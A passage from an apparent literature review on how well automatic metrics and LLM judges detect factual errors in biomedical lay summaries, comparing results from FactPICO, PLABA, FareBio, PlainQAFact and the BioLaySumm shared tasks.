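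Tests can also mix wording faults with factual errors. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a commercial judge with an open entailment model on altered radiology reports. Which one did better depended on whether typos and repeated text counted as errors along with wrong findings.

### The worry about cautious rewriting

If source-based metrics respond to shared wording, they will favour systems that change little. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022) reports that density, which rises with the length of the passages copied from the source, matched human judgements of faithfulness about as well as metrics trained for the purpose. Ramprasad and Wallace found a similar pattern in six newer metrics, including AlignScore and the LLM judge. They trained a small classifier on surface features such as shared word pairs,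 then sorted summaries by how well it predicted the human labels. All six metrics did best where the surface features gave the right answer and much worse where they were misleading.

Cripwell, Legrand and Gardent (2024), in *Evaluating Document Simplification*, compared four systems that simplify news stories with professional editors. All four scored higher than the editors on SummaC (0.65 or 0.66 against 0.61) and on QAFactEval. They also kept more of the original wording, and the system that kept the most had the highest scores. Cripwell and colleagues assume that the editors' versions were faithful, and conclude that the systems scored higher by being conservative. That assumption isn't entirely safe, because Devaraj and colleagues found insertions in professionally simplified news.

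The metrics did worse in their test on Wikipedia articles, where people judged whether each simplified paragraph was consistent with the original. SummaC and QAFactEval both ranked the four systems in exactly the opposite order to the human ratings. The top system on both metrics got 63% approval from the raters, and the bottom one got 76%. Copying doesn't explain this reversal. The top system often deleted whole paragraphs. The raters counted this against it, but the metrics, in the form that checks only what the output says, did not.

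Text copied from the source is usually faithful to it. *FEQA* (2020), which introduced an early question-answering metric, makes this point about summarisers that copy whole sentences, and *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) found that more extractive summaries tended to be more faithful. A good metric should therefore correlate with copying to some extent, so a correlation alone does not prove bias.

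The 2021 paper accounts for copying by training a series of control models that copy to different degrees and plotting the faithfulness of each. A new system gets credit only if it is more faithful than a control model that copies about as much.

Testing metrics on reworded text that keeps the same facts seems the right approach for lay summaries, where copying technical text defeats the purpose. Evgin and colleagues trained four models to write eLife summaries. The model with the highest SummaC score, 0.99, wrote the hardest text, at a US school grade level of 15.7, while the model with the easiest text, at grade 12.2, scored 0.87. A reader who saw only these SummaC scores would pick the summaries that a lay person is least likely to understand. The pattern did not hold on PLOS, where the hardest text had the lowest SummaC score of the four.

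## Agreement with expert judgement

Edited summaries show how a metric responds to changes that researchers have chosen. To test whether it detects the mistakes real systems make, researchers compare its scores with people's ratings of the same summaries. In an early comparison using news, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) found that ROUGE and BERTScore agreed only weakly with people's judgements of whether a summary was faithful. Ratings from *SummEval* (2021), another collection of news summaries, show a similar pattern for consistency. Medical summaries are harder to rate because the raters have to understand clinical trials.

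### How FactPICO collected its ratings

*FactPICO* has expert ratings of 345 lay summaries, which three LLMs wrote from the abstracts of 115 randomised controlled trials. The researchers left out any abstract that already had a human-written lay summary in PubMed, in case the models had seen it in training. They prompted GPT-4 and Llama-2 to explain each abstract to a child of about ten, but prompted Alpaca only to make it easier for non-native speakers of English.

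Two medical students in their fifth year rated the summaries. They gave each one separate ratings for its account of the population, intervention, comparator and outcome, on this scale:

- 4: accurate
- 3: somewhat inaccurate or vague
- 2: severely inaccurate, or missing a critical detail
- 1: missing altogether

The experts rated the trial's findings on a similar scale and gave a reason for each rating. They also marked information that the models had added, but these ratings do not cover it.

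The scale combines accuracy with coverage. A summary that never mentions the placebo group gets 1 for the comparator, even if every sentence in it is true. AlignScore does not penalise omissions, so even a perfect version of it would not match the students' rating of such a summary.

### Agreement between experts as a ceiling

No metric can agree perfectly with experts who disagree with each other. If the ratings of two equally careful experts correlate at 0.64, then under the usual model of random rating errors, a metric that measured true quality exactly would correlate at only 0.8 (the square root of 0.64) with either expert.

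The two students disagreed often at first. After they both rated 30 summaries, the researchers clarified the instructions, had them rate 30 more and asked them to settle their largest disagreements by discussion. The students then rated 15 new summaries separately. Their agreement on these, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.80 for the intervention, 0.73 for the comparator, 0.60 for the outcome and 0.56 for the population. On the findings, which they never discussed, it was 0.47 across all 75 summaries. With four possible ratings, this means they chose the same one about 60% of the time.

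Some of these disagreements are reasonable. One rater noticed that a summary of a trial comparing morphine with triamcinolone omitted bupivacaine, a drug given with both. The rater thought this unimportant and called the description of the intervention accurate, but another careful rater could have given it a 3.

The researchers measured how often the students agreed but not how closely their ratings correlated, so the highest correlation a metric could reach with those ratings is unknown. This limit is probably higher for the average of the five ratings than for any one of them, because averaging cancels out some of the disagreements.

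### Single summaries and whole systems

The table compares the metrics with the students' average ratings. The first column of numbers is Kendall's tau across individual summaries. The other columns are average scores for each system's summaries. The metrics use different scales, so only the order of these scores within a row matters.

| Rater or metric | Tau with the experts | Alpaca | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
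|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | | 3.53 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| AlignScore | 0.244 | 0.884 | 0.683 | 0.610 |
| QAFactEval | 0.289 | 3.680 | 1.976 | 1.894 |
| QuestEval | 0.290 | 0.547 | 0.415 | 0.412 |
| DAE | 0.152 | 0.654 | 0.317 | 0.379 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.475 | 3.608 | 3.528 | 3.152 |
| Llama-2 as judge | 0.055 | 3.375 | 3.225 | 3.128 |
| Mistral as judge | 0.047 | 3.619 | 3.297 | 3.447 |

Ignoring ties, AlignScore's tau of 0.244 means that it ordered about 62% of summary pairs the same way as the experts, compared with 50% for guessing and about 74% for the GPT-4 judge. AlignScore did best on the findings, with a tau of 0.242, and worst on the intervention (0.117) and the comparator (0.140). Omitted comparators may explain part of the low comparator score, but not all of it, because QuestEval, which does penalise omissions, reached only 0.177 there.

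Of all the metrics, AlignScore also had the score distribution closest to that of the experts' ratings. This is of little use by itself, because a metric can produce the right proportion of high and low scores but assign them to the wrong summaries.

AlignScore ranked the three systems in the same order as the experts. This is weak evidence, since a random ordering of three systems would match the experts' one time in six. The Llama-2 judge also matched the experts' order, although its ratings of individual summaries had almost no relation to theirs. An average over 115 summaries can reveal a small, consistent difference between systems even when the individual scores are mostly noise.

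The order also matches how much each system copied. ROUGE-L between the summaries and their abstracts was 0.479 for Alpaca, 0.146 for GPT-4 and 0.136 for Llama-2. Alpaca's summaries were slightly harder to read than the abstracts by a standard formula, while the other two systems' summaries were almost three US school grades easier. The experts found Alpaca's text the most accurate, so AlignScore correctly ranked it first, but a metric that measured only copying would have done the same.

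Much of AlignScore's 0.244 could come from the same source. The correlation appears to cover all 345 summaries together, so a metric can raise its correlation simply by scoring Alpaca's summaries above the rest. AlignScore may agree even less with the experts when ranking GPT-4's summaries against each other, which is closer to what someone checking a single system's output needs to judge.

According to You and Guo, many FactPICO summaries contain incomplete or incoherent sentences. Current models rarely write such sentences, so the collection is weaker evidence of how the metrics would handle factual errors in fluent text.

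FactPICO has no reference summaries and computes ROUGE-L against the source, which is not how ROUGE is normally used. It does not test BERTScore on the summaries.

### Four references for every sentence

The best evidence on ROUGE and BERTScore comes from a contest described in *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track*. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, sets shared tasks so that research teams can compare their software. In 2023 the organisers chose 40 health questions that a member of the public might ask and found ten abstracts for each. Teams had to rewrite all 400 abstracts in plain language, with a plain version of each original sentence. Some systems rewrote a whole abstract at once, and software then matched their output to the original sentences.

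The references were unusually good because three of the organisers each rewrote every abstract and hired science writers supplied a fourth version. Experts in science writing then judged the systems' output on three important sentences from each of 40 abstracts. They rated completeness (how much of the original's information the new sentence kept) and faithfulness (whether its points matched the original's), and the organisers averaged the two into an accuracy score. Where two experts judged the same sentences, their agreement was 0.88 for completeness and 0.81 for faithfulness, on a scale similar to FactPICO's. This agreement is high, but the overlap covered only three abstracts, and a single sentence next to its original is probably easier to judge than a whole summary.

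The organisers measured the Pearson correlation, which shows how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, between each metric and the experts' ratings of single sentences:

| Metric | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| BLEU | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| SARI | 0.26 | 0.16 |

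SARI, a metric designed for text simplification, compares the output with both the original and the references. It did worse than plain word matching.

BERTScore's 0.63 from the contest can't be compared with AlignScore's 0.244 in FactPICO. The contest's accuracy score gives completeness half the weight, and a reference-based metric is well suited to measuring completeness. The contest also asked for a plain version of each original sentence, which probably keeps the output closer to the references than a free summary would be. The organisers did not report a correlation for faithfulness alone.

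The range of quality among the systems probably raised the correlations too. The table shows the seven systems that the experts judged in the first round, with both scores out of 100. The ROUGE-1 scores cover the whole test set, while the faithfulness ratings cover only the sampled sentences.

| System | ROUGE-1 | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Bosch: Llama, trained for the task | 71.8 | 94.4 |
| George Mason University: GPT-4 | 60.9 | 90.6 |
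| University of Manchester: BART | 60.2 | 70.5 |
| Organisers: GPT-3.5, whole abstract at once | 57.6 | 88.5 |
| Organisers: GPT-3.5, sentence by sentence | 53.3 | 94.0 |
| PT3M team: BioBART | 46.2 | 9.0 |
| Organisers: Falcon | 11.1 | 18.8 |

ROUGE-1 ranked the two weakest systems last. Kendall's tau between ROUGE-1 and faithfulness is 0.52 across all seven systems, but 0.20 without those two. Manchester's system scored seven points higher on ROUGE-1 than GPT-3.5 working sentence by sentence, although its faithfulness was more than 20 points lower. GPT-3.5 had no examples to imitate, so it had less chance to pick up the style of the references. The Bosch system had training data for the task, and its ROUGE-1 was 18 points higher than GPT-3.5's, with almost the same faithfulness.

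In a second round, different experts also judged the human-written references, without knowing which texts were human. The four sets of references scored between 93.0 and 99.2 for accuracy, averaging 96.2, and GPT-3.5 scored 97.7. When a system makes errors about as rarely as the people who wrote the references, its distance from those references shows very little about its accuracy.

Rare errors can still be serious. When GPT-3.5 had to rewrite a sentence saying that a study involved 308 women who had recently given birth, it also made up results for the study, including a figure of 61.4% for neck and shoulder pain. It rewrote nearly all the rest of the abstract accurately. The average for a system like this remains excellent even though that summary gives readers invented statistics.

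Because the metrics had agreed poorly with the experts, the organisers wrote no new references for the 2024 contest and spent the money on expert ratings of every sentence from all 19 entries.

### A reversed ranking from lay raters

AlignScore succeeded in ordering the FactPICO systems, but not the systems in *Towards Understanding LLM Generated Biomedical Lay Summaries* (Salvi, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers scored lay summaries from five systems on PLABA, the collection of rewritten abstracts that the contest also used as training data. Two computer science students then rated a sample from 1 to 5 for agreement with the abstract. BioMistral, a medical language model, appears twice, once with extra training on the task and once with only a prompt and examples.

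| System | ROUGE-1 | SummaC | AlignScore | Students' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral, prompted | 0.443 | 82.3 | 87.7 | 3.94 |
| Llama 3 | 0.547 | 47.9 | 81.4 | 4.40 |
| BioMistral, trained | 0.634 | 54.5 | 79.9 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4 | 0.548 | 34.0 | 75.7 | 4.15 |
| Mistral Large | 0.528 | 32.3 | 70.7 | 4.84 |

AlignScore was highest for the system the students rated lowest and lowest for the one they rated highest. Across the five systems, tau with the students' ratings is -0.4 for AlignScore, -0.6 for SummaC and 0 for ROUGE-1. The prompted BioMistral often repeated the abstract or left out crucial information, and the researchers conclude that the two source-based metrics, AlignScore and SummaC, give higher scores to text similar to the abstract.

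The study is too small to show that AlignScore ranks systems backwards. The sample had at most 15 PLABA abstracts, and the raters had not studied biology since tenth grade, so they could easily miss a wrong drug name. They may also have trusted the summaries they understood best, since Mistral Large got their highest ratings for completeness and readability as well. Their scale lowered the rating for significant omissions, which counts against BioMistral, but AlignScore does not measure omissions.

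As in FactPICO, AlignScore was highest for the system that stayed closest to the abstract. The medical students in one study rated that system the most accurate of three, while the computer science students in the other rated the corresponding system the least accurate of five. AlignScore's agreement with people's ratings of systems therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the system that copies most is also the best.

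### FareBio and its labels

For FareBio, seven LLMs each wrote lay summaries of 25 full articles, and annotators labelled the factuality of individual sentences in the 175 summaries. To test metrics on this dataset, You and Guo joined the sentences labelled as factual in each summary into one text and those labelled as non-factual into another, which gave 174 correct texts and 33 wrong ones.

AlignScore's AUC-ROC on these texts was 81.0, so it scored a correct text above a wrong one about four times out of five. That is lower than on the summaries that GPT-4o had altered, where it reached about 90. The other results were close:

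- QuestEval: 86.4
- Llama 3.1 8B as judge: 83.0
- SummaC: 82.5
- QAFactEval: 81.6
- GPT-4o as judge: 75.7
- DAE: 53.4

With only 33 wrong texts, the uncertainty is large. AlignScore's 99% confidence interval runs from 65.9 to 93.0, which includes the scores of every other listed metric except DAE. AlignScore no longer has the wide lead over SummaC that it had on the altered summaries. QuestEval, one of the weakest metrics on those summaries, has the highest score here.

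You and Guo point out several faults in the labels. The most serious is that annotators labelled a sentence as factual if they could trace it to the article, even if it misreported the article. If an article gives a dose of 5 mg and a summary changes it to 50 mg, the sentence could still count as correct, and a metric that detected the error would be penalised. Under this rule, the texts labelled as wrong consist of statements that annotators could not trace to the article, so the test measures whether a metric detects false additions and doesn't cover reversed findings or changed numbers.

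Agreement between annotators was 0.48, measured on only 34 sentences, and nobody resolved their disagreements. Regrouping the sentences also removed the difficulty of finding one error among many. If a summary has nine sound sentences and one invented one, the test treats it as a correct text of nine sentences and a wrong text of one, so AlignScore never averages the invented sentence with the sound ones. The 81.0 shows that AlignScore can often detect an unsupported statement on its own, in summaries that LLMs really wrote, but not how often it would pick out the summary that contained the statement.

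### LLM judges against experts

GPT-4 agreed with the experts in FactPICO much more closely than any specialised metric did, but part of its advantage came from its instructions. These included much the same questions the students were given, which indicated that a missing comparator should lower the rating. Tau between GPT-4's and the experts' ratings for each part of the trial was 0.56 for the findings and 0.51 for the comparator, but only 0.32 for the population, 0.26 for the outcome and 0.23 for the intervention. The experts' averages for the outcome and intervention were mostly above 3.5 out of 4, so there were few clear differences for a judge to detect.

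The GPT-4 judge often gave high ratings to summaries with factual errors, and some of its explanations left out critical errors. The version that first extracted the parts of the trial from both texts had practically the same tau, 0.474, but its ratings were more evenly spread. It was also stricter, with an average rating of about 2.9 across the three systems, compared with 3.3 for the experts and 3.4 for the ordinary GPT-4 judge.

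GPT-4 might also favour summaries that it wrote itself. The researchers saw no sign of this, and the averages mostly support them. GPT-4 rated its own summaries 0.20 higher than the experts did, but it also overrated Llama-2's by 0.15 and Alpaca's by 0.08. The differences between these figures are small, though a comparison of three systems can't rule out a slight preference.

The three small judges, Llama-2, Alpaca and Mistral, had taus of 0.08 or less. Llama-2's written reasons often reflected a correct reading of the medical text but ended in the wrong conclusion. The researchers also used BERTScore to compare the judges' reasons with the experts', and warn against relying on it. One expert wrote that the comparator, a placebo, was mentioned. Llama-2's longer explanation made the same point but got a BERTScore of -0.18. Alpaca's stock phrases could score well because they tended to repeat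 the wording of the rating scale, which the experts also used.

GPT-4o's results on FareBio are harder to interpret. It separated nearly all the altered summaries from the correct ones, but it scored 75.7 on FareBio, lower than the much smaller Llama 3.1. Real errors may be harder to detect than planted ones. But a judge would also lose marks for noticing distorted sentences in texts labelled correct, and You and Guo think faults in the labels probably lowered GPT-4o's score. Its results on FareBio also varied more, with a standard deviation of 17 points over five runs, compared with 2.9 for Llama 3.1. Averaging several runs would reduce this variation but cost more.

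The newer judges that Ha and colleagues used agreed more closely with people, but they had an easier task because they did not have to search a source for evidence.

Neither study shows whether the remaining disagreement comes from the judge or from the experts. To find out, researchers could have another expert rate the same summaries and calculate their tau with the original ratings. A tau of about 0.5 on FactPICO would mean that even the GPT-4 judge already agrees with the experts about as well as another expert does, while 0.8 would mean that the judge still misses much of what experts agree on.

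## Explanations that are absent from the source

One abstract in *FactPICO* describes a trial of pain relief after third molar removal, and Llama-2's lay summary uses the term "wisdom teeth" instead. Another abstract reports a trial of botulinum toxin for neck pain in people with chronic whiplash, and GPT-4's summary adds that whiplash is an injury that happens when the head jerks hard. The medical students who rated the summaries marked both changes as added information and judged both correct.

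A metric that compares a summary only with its source may score the two changes quite differently. Third molars and wisdom teeth are the same teeth, so the abstract entails the reworded sentence, and the metric should accept it if its language model has learned that the terms are equivalent. The whiplash definition is harder to verify because the abstract doesn't mention heads jerking. AlignScore requires a passage to support everything in a sentence, and the abstract supports only part of this one.

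The definition can also lower the score of the text around it. GPT-4 put the definition in the same sentence as the purpose of the trial, which it reported accurately, and AlignScore gives each sentence a single score. QAFactEval has a similar problem. Suppose it writes one question for each of five noun phrases in that sentence, and two of the phrases belong to the definition. The answers to questions such as "What happens if your head jerks hard?" are not in the abstract, so both questions score 0 and the sentence gets at most 60% of full marks.

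A source-based metric can penalise explanations in general without detecting the false ones. The abstract does not support GPT-4's correct definition of whiplash, but it would not have supported a description of whiplash as an infection of the neck either, and it contains little that could show which is right. Reference-based metrics have much the same problem. In the APPLS tests, ROUGE and BERTScore fell whether the added text was a correct definition or an unrelated sentence.

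AlignScore is meant to reject statements that the source doesn't support, even true ones, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the summary is wrong.

### How much of a lay summary is explanation

Explanations make up a large share of good lay summaries. Experts labelled the 2,740 sentences in PlainFact, You and Guo's collection of 200 human-written summaries. They classed 1,213 (44%) as elaborative explanations and the rest as simplifications of the source. About two thirds of the explanations, or roughly three in ten of all the sentences (about 800), could not be checked against the abstract.

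As a made-up example, suppose a summary has 14 sentences, the usual length in PlainFact, and four of them are true explanations that the abstract doesn't support. If these four score 0.10 each and the other ten score 0.90, the summary's AlignScore is 0.67. A second 14-sentence summary that explains nothing and gets the dose wrong in one sentence would score 0.84 on the same assumptions, even though it is less helpful and less accurate.

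The true share of unsupported sentences is uncertain, partly because the experts often disagreed (their agreement was 0.43, where 0 is chance). PlainFact also contains some of the most readable summaries in CELLS, which probably explain more than most. A sentence that the abstract doesn't support may still come from the study. Most of the PlainFact summaries describe Cochrane reviews, and Cochrane tells its authors to add nothing new, so some of the apparent additions may come from the full review, which can be far longer than its abstract. Scoring such a summary against the full text would raise its score somewhat, but it would not help with a definition of whiplash, which trial reports don't include.

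### How often the additions are false

In *FactPICO*, the explanations added by 2023 language models were false often enough that a metric could not ignore them. The students marked every word or phrase that added to or changed the abstract's information and judged whether it was factual. Separately, they looked for statements that contradicted the abstract.

| System | False additions | Summaries with at least one | Contradictions | Summaries with at least one |
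|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 8 | 7.0% | 11 | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 | 53 | 31.3% | 16 | 10.4% |
| Llama-2 | 57 | 38.3% | 36 | 25.2% |

The article defines GPT-4's 31.3% in two ways. The main text gives it as the share of GPT-4's additions that were false, and the results caption gives it as the share of summaries with at least one false addition. The caption must be right, because 36 of GPT-4's 115 summaries is 31.3%, whereas 53 false additions would not be 31.3% of any whole number of additions.

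GPT-4's summaries were three times as likely to contain a false addition as a contradiction, though this ratio is rough because the students agreed poorly about contradictions. Alpaca made few false additions, but it copied much of the abstract and explained little. GPT-4 and Llama-2 were writing for a child, which encourages explanation and, with it, some false additions. Current models probably make fewer of them, so the percentages are dated.

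The students considered more than whether a statement was true. One abstract reported that morphine injected into the knee relieved osteoarthritis pain as well as a steroid did, with fewer side effects. GPT-4's summary ended by suggesting that a morphine injection could be the better choice for a "granny or grandpa" with osteoarthritis. A student marked this as non-factual and as bad advice, "even though the information within is technically true". A metric that checked each statement against a textbook would probably accept the sentence.

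The students agreed well on whether an addition was correct (0.86 on the same kind of scale, for the 48 additions both had marked), but less on which sentences contained added information (0.65). People with medical training seem to find it easier to check an explanation than to decide what counts as one.

FactPICO did not test any metric on the added information, because checking it requires sources other than the abstract. The metrics still scored whole summaries, including the additions, while the ratings used for comparison covered only the parts of the trial and its findings. Correct explanations may therefore have lowered the measured agreement. The researchers noticed that many metrics were stricter than the students and suggest that the metrics may have penalised accurate explanations as errors, though they did not test this. In a separate pilot study on the same summaries, You and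 Guo concluded that existing metrics are not sensitive to whether added information is true.

FareBio, a collection of LLM-written summaries of full articles, has a separate label for statements that are true but absent from the article. You and Guo found such statements in 53 summaries and non-factual ones in 33. By that count, a metric that flagged everything missing from the article would raise more false alarms than real ones. FareBio's labels are unreliable, so the ratio could be quite different with better labels.

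### How PlainQAFact checks an explanation

You and Guo designed PlainQAFact to check explanations against medical reference works as well as the abstract. It works in six steps:

1. A small trained classifier labels each sentence of the summary as a simplification of the source or an elaborative explanation.
2. For an explanation, the program searches medical textbooks and StatPearls, an online collection of clinical reference articles, and joins the passages it finds to the abstract. For a simplification, it uses the abstract alone.
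3. The language model Llama 3.1 picks out phrases in the sentence that could be answers to questions.
4. A second model writes a question for each phrase.
5. A question-answering model answers each question from the text assembled in step 2, and BERTScore measures how close its answer is to the original phrase.
6. The program averages the sentence scores, so explanations and simplifications count in proportion to their number.

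In one of You and Guo's examples, a lay summary lists ways to reduce consumption of sugar-sweetened beverages (SSB), including limiting their availability in schools. The program picked out "SSB" and generated a question about what schools should limit. Using a retrieved passage about limits on unhealthy foods in schools, the model gave the answer "nutrient-poor or high-sugar goods". This answer is broader than sugary drinks but close enough to earn a good score.

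BERTScore is better suited to step 5 than to comparing whole summaries. A wrong phrase is a tiny part of a 200-word text, but in step 5 the phrase is all that BERTScore compares. It can also give partial credit to an answer in different words, as in the sugary drinks example. You and Guo tried replacing it with LERC, the trained model that QAFactEval uses to compare answers. The AUC-ROC on PlainFact fell only from 96.4 to 95.5, but the correlation with the correct labels fell from 81.3 to 75.9 out of 100. They suggest that LERC, which was trained on human ratings of other kinds of text, adapts less well to medicine. BERTScore presumably still handles numbers and opposites poorly, since "2 mg" and "5 mg" are similar even in short texts, but the experiment didn't test each kind of error separately.

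### Testing the explanations alone

To test how metrics handle explanations, You and Guo took only the sentences that the experts had labelled as explanations and grouped them by summary. This gave 392 short texts, some with the original sentences and some with versions that GPT-4o had altered. A good metric should score the originals higher.

PlainQAFact's AUC-ROC was 83.3, so it scored a correct text above an altered one about five times out of six. QAFactEval was the best of the older metrics at 79.3. AlignScore therefore scored no higher than that, at least 13 points below the 92.5 it reached on the complete PlainFact summaries. AlignScore is still of some use here, because some explanations can be checked against the abstract, and an altered sentence may conflict with something the abstract mentions in passing.

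GPT-4o scored 88.7 as a judge, 5.4 points higher than PlainQAFact. It can probably draw on medical knowledge from its training, which helps when a summary explains a term such as whiplash but is a weakness when a trial contradicts accepted opinion. The 5.4-point gap is uncertain because GPT-4o's results varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points over five runs against 0.1 for PlainQAFact. Llama 3.1 scored only 67.0 as a judge, although PlainQAFact uses the same model to pick out answers. Breaking the task into questions and supplying the evidence evidently makes up for much of a small model's weakness as a judge.

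A separate experiment shows how much of the improvement comes from the reference works. You and Guo gave PlainQAFact different combinations of evidence for the explanations and measured the AUC-ROC on explanations alone and on whole summaries:

| Evidence | Explanations only | Whole summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 72.8 | 94.3 |
| Textbooks | 70.6 | 93.0 |
| StatPearls | 72.5 | 93.3 |
| Textbooks and StatPearls | 75.4 | 94.8 |
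| Abstract and textbooks | 78.2 | 95.4 |
| Abstract and StatPearls | 78.3 | 95.9 |
| All three | 81.0 | 96.4 |

The complete method scores 81.0 here and 83.3 in the previous test, probably because the classifier, rather than the experts, chose the explanations this time. On sentences that the classifier labelled as simplifications, the abstract alone gave 94.8. Those texts were about as short as the ones made of explanations, so the 72.8 is due to evidence missing from the abstract rather than to length.

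Textbooks alone and StatPearls alone did no better than the abstract, and the two together beat it by less than three points on the explanations. Adding both to the abstract raised the score by eight points. Lay explanations often mix general knowledge with details of the study, which may be why both the reference works and the abstract are needed. The gain on whole summaries was only about two points, partly because the score was already high and every altered summary also had errors in its simplifications. For a real summary whose only error is a false definition, the reference works could help much more than they did on these whole summaries.

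When You and Guo removed the classifier and searched the reference works for every sentence, the score on whole summaries fell to 93.2, below the 94.3 for using the abstract alone. Irrelevant passages apparently gave the question-answering model more chances to pick a wrong answer. The classifier is therefore needed, but it was trained on PlainFact, the collection used for these tests, so PlainQAFact's results there may be inflated. On the random sample from CELLS, its lead over QAFactEval was only 0.3 points.

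### True explanations that still fail

PlainQAFact can reject a true explanation if its search finds the wrong passage. One summary correctly describes a contraceptive patch as a small, thin, adhesive square that goes on the skin. The search returned instructions for dressing a skin graft. When asked what kind of square the patch was, the model answered with a petrolatum-soaked gauze strip, and the explanation scored below 0.5.

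Another error came from a sentence in a lay summary of the same review, which said that the researchers looked at how well the methods prevented pregnancy. The program generated a question about what the methods were meant to prevent, and the model answered "cycle control". You and Guo attribute this to the classifier, which labelled a plain restatement of the abstract as an explanation. But the evidence still included the abstract, whose opening words are about "contraceptive effectiveness", so the model also failed to connect "contraceptive" with preventing pregnancy. The same problem with everyday wording affects metrics that don't use search.

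One summary recommends that government officials, business people and health professionals work with researchers on the effects of such measures, and the program generated a question about "What officials" should do so. A recommendation like this isn't true or false in the way a definition is, so a textbook can hardly confirm it. You and Guo consider this a limit of question-based metrics in general.

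Using outside evidence also means that PlainQAFact measures the factuality of explanations, not just their faithfulness to the abstract. This suits a definition of whiplash but is riskier when a trial overturns accepted opinion. Suppose a trial finds that a common drug does not prevent strokes, a lay summary claims that it does, and the classifier mistakes this claim for background. A textbook written before the trial would then support the false claim, and the abstract that contradicts it would be only part of the evidence. The opposite mistake is less dangerous but probably common. If the classifier takes a true definition for a simplification, PlainQAFact checks it against the abstract alone and gives it the low score that the search was supposed to prevent.

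### The failure on FareBio

PlainQAFact had an AUC-ROC of 66.1 on the LLM-written summaries in FareBio, compared with 81.0 for AlignScore and 86.4 for QuestEval. Only DAE scored lower than PlainQAFact. The low score is surprising because FareBio's wrong texts consist of statements that the annotators could not trace to the article, which is the kind of text PlainQAFact was built to check.

You and Guo offer four reasons. FareBio's labels apply to single sentences, its summaries come from full articles rather than abstracts, only 33 of its 207 texts are wrong, and all its summaries are written by LLMs and lack labels for explanations. These difficulties also affected the other metrics, most of which scored above 80. The imbalance between right and wrong texts makes an AUC-ROC less certain but doesn't lower it. That uncertainty leaves room for chance, since the confidence interval for AlignScore's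 result begins at 65.9, just below PlainQAFact's score.

Article length is the most convincing of the four. PlainQAFact (You and Guo) limited every model to 512 tokens of input, which is enough for an abstract and a short passage but not for most of a full article. If the program cuts off the rest, it loses the evidence for many true sentences. AlignScore avoids this by processing the article in chunks.

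Reference works may also be the wrong evidence for checking what LLMs invent. An LLM summarising a trial can make up a result or a number of patients as easily as a definition, and no textbook contains that trial's results. A passage on the same disease could share enough vocabulary with the invented result to produce a similar-looking answer, which BERTScore would then reward.

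## Metrics as rankings and training rewards

Researchers also use these metrics to rank and train systems, so a metric that misses factual errors can lead to a greater number of inaccurate summaries.

The main public ranking is BioLaySumm, a lay-summary competition that the BioNLP workshop on biomedical language processing hosted in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each team submits its system's lay summaries of 142 new articles from PLOS and 142 from eLife, and the organisers score the summaries automatically.

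### BARTScore and the BART baseline

Goldsack, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of the BioLaySumm 2023 Shared Task on Lay Summarization*, explain how they ranked the 20 teams in the first edition. They used three criteria:

- relevance: ROUGE and BERTScore against the human-written lay summary
- readability: two formulas for reading difficulty
- factuality: BARTScore, which relies on the language model BART

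They ranked the systems on each criterion and added up the three ranks. They had planned to use a second factuality metric, FactCC, but dropped it because it was unreliable for this task in early tests. BARTScore alone therefore accounted for a third of the combined ranking.

The organisers also entered a simple baseline, a pair of BART models they had trained on the two journals. It came second overall and first on factuality, with a BARTScore of -0.83 (closer to zero is better) against -1.12 for the next system. The organisers suspected that a metric built on BART might be biased towards text written by BART. They decided that the results didn't support this, because many teams used BART and their scores varied widely, with one team's -3.41 the second-worst of all. But a biased metric can still give a poor BART system a low score. A proper test would compare BART with other systems whose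 summaries people had judged equally faithful.

In 2024 the organisers replaced BARTScore with AlignScore and SummaC, saying that BARTScore favoured BART-based systems (Goldsack, Scarton and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the BioLaySumm 2024 Shared Task on the Lay Summarization*). They give no figures for this bias. The baseline's rankings fit the claim, as it came first of 21 entries on BARTScore in 2023 and, when they used it again in 2024, 21st of 53 on AlignScore. But 18 teams used LLMs in 2024, up from three in 2023, so the baseline might have dropped under any metric.

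Teams had already used BARTScore, which the organisers soon abandoned, to choose their systems. Phan, Tran and Trieu (2023), in *VBD-NLP at BioLaySumm Task 1*, picked their system for PLOS because it had their best BARTScore on the validation data, -1.331. Another of their systems scored -1.333 and produced text almost three US school grades easier to read, although its ROUGE-1 was five points lower.

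### How the later rankings work

Since 2024 the organisers have averaged scores instead of adding ranks:

1. They scale each metric so that the worst entry gets 0 and the best gets 1. A score s becomes (s - lowest) / (highest - lowest). For the reading-difficulty formulas, where lower is better, they subtract the result from 1.
2. They average the scaled metrics within each criterion.
3. They average the three criteria.

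In 2025 they added BLEU and METEOR to the relevance criterion. The readability criterion combined three formulas with LENS, a model trained to rate simplified text, and the factuality criterion combined AlignScore and SummaC.

This scaling makes every result depend on the other entries. In 2024 one entry had a reading level of grade 36, while the other 52 ranged from 10.5 to 17.9. After scaling, those 52 all scored between 0.71 and 1 on grade level, so the outlier reduced the influence of grade level on how they ranked.

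The entry with the highest AlignScore in 2024 (93.1 out of 100) finished 32nd, while the winner scored 80.0. Six entries scored above 91, and five of those produced summaries at a reading level of grade 14 or higher, compared with 11.8 for the winner. The other criteria let a system make up for a lower factuality score, which kept the ranking from simply favouring hard-to-read text with a high AlignScore.

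### When AlignScore and SummaC disagree

*Overview of the BioLaySumm 2025 Shared Task on Lay Summarization* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 entries for plain lay summaries. Only one team, SUWMIT, beat the organisers' two baselines. The table shows five of the entries.

| Rank | Entry | ROUGE | BERTScore | Grade level | AlignScore | SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SUWMIT | 0.370 | 0.864 | 11.74 | 0.750 | 0.682 |
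| 2 | Llama 3 baseline | 0.366 | 0.863 | 12.20 | 0.722 | 0.644 |
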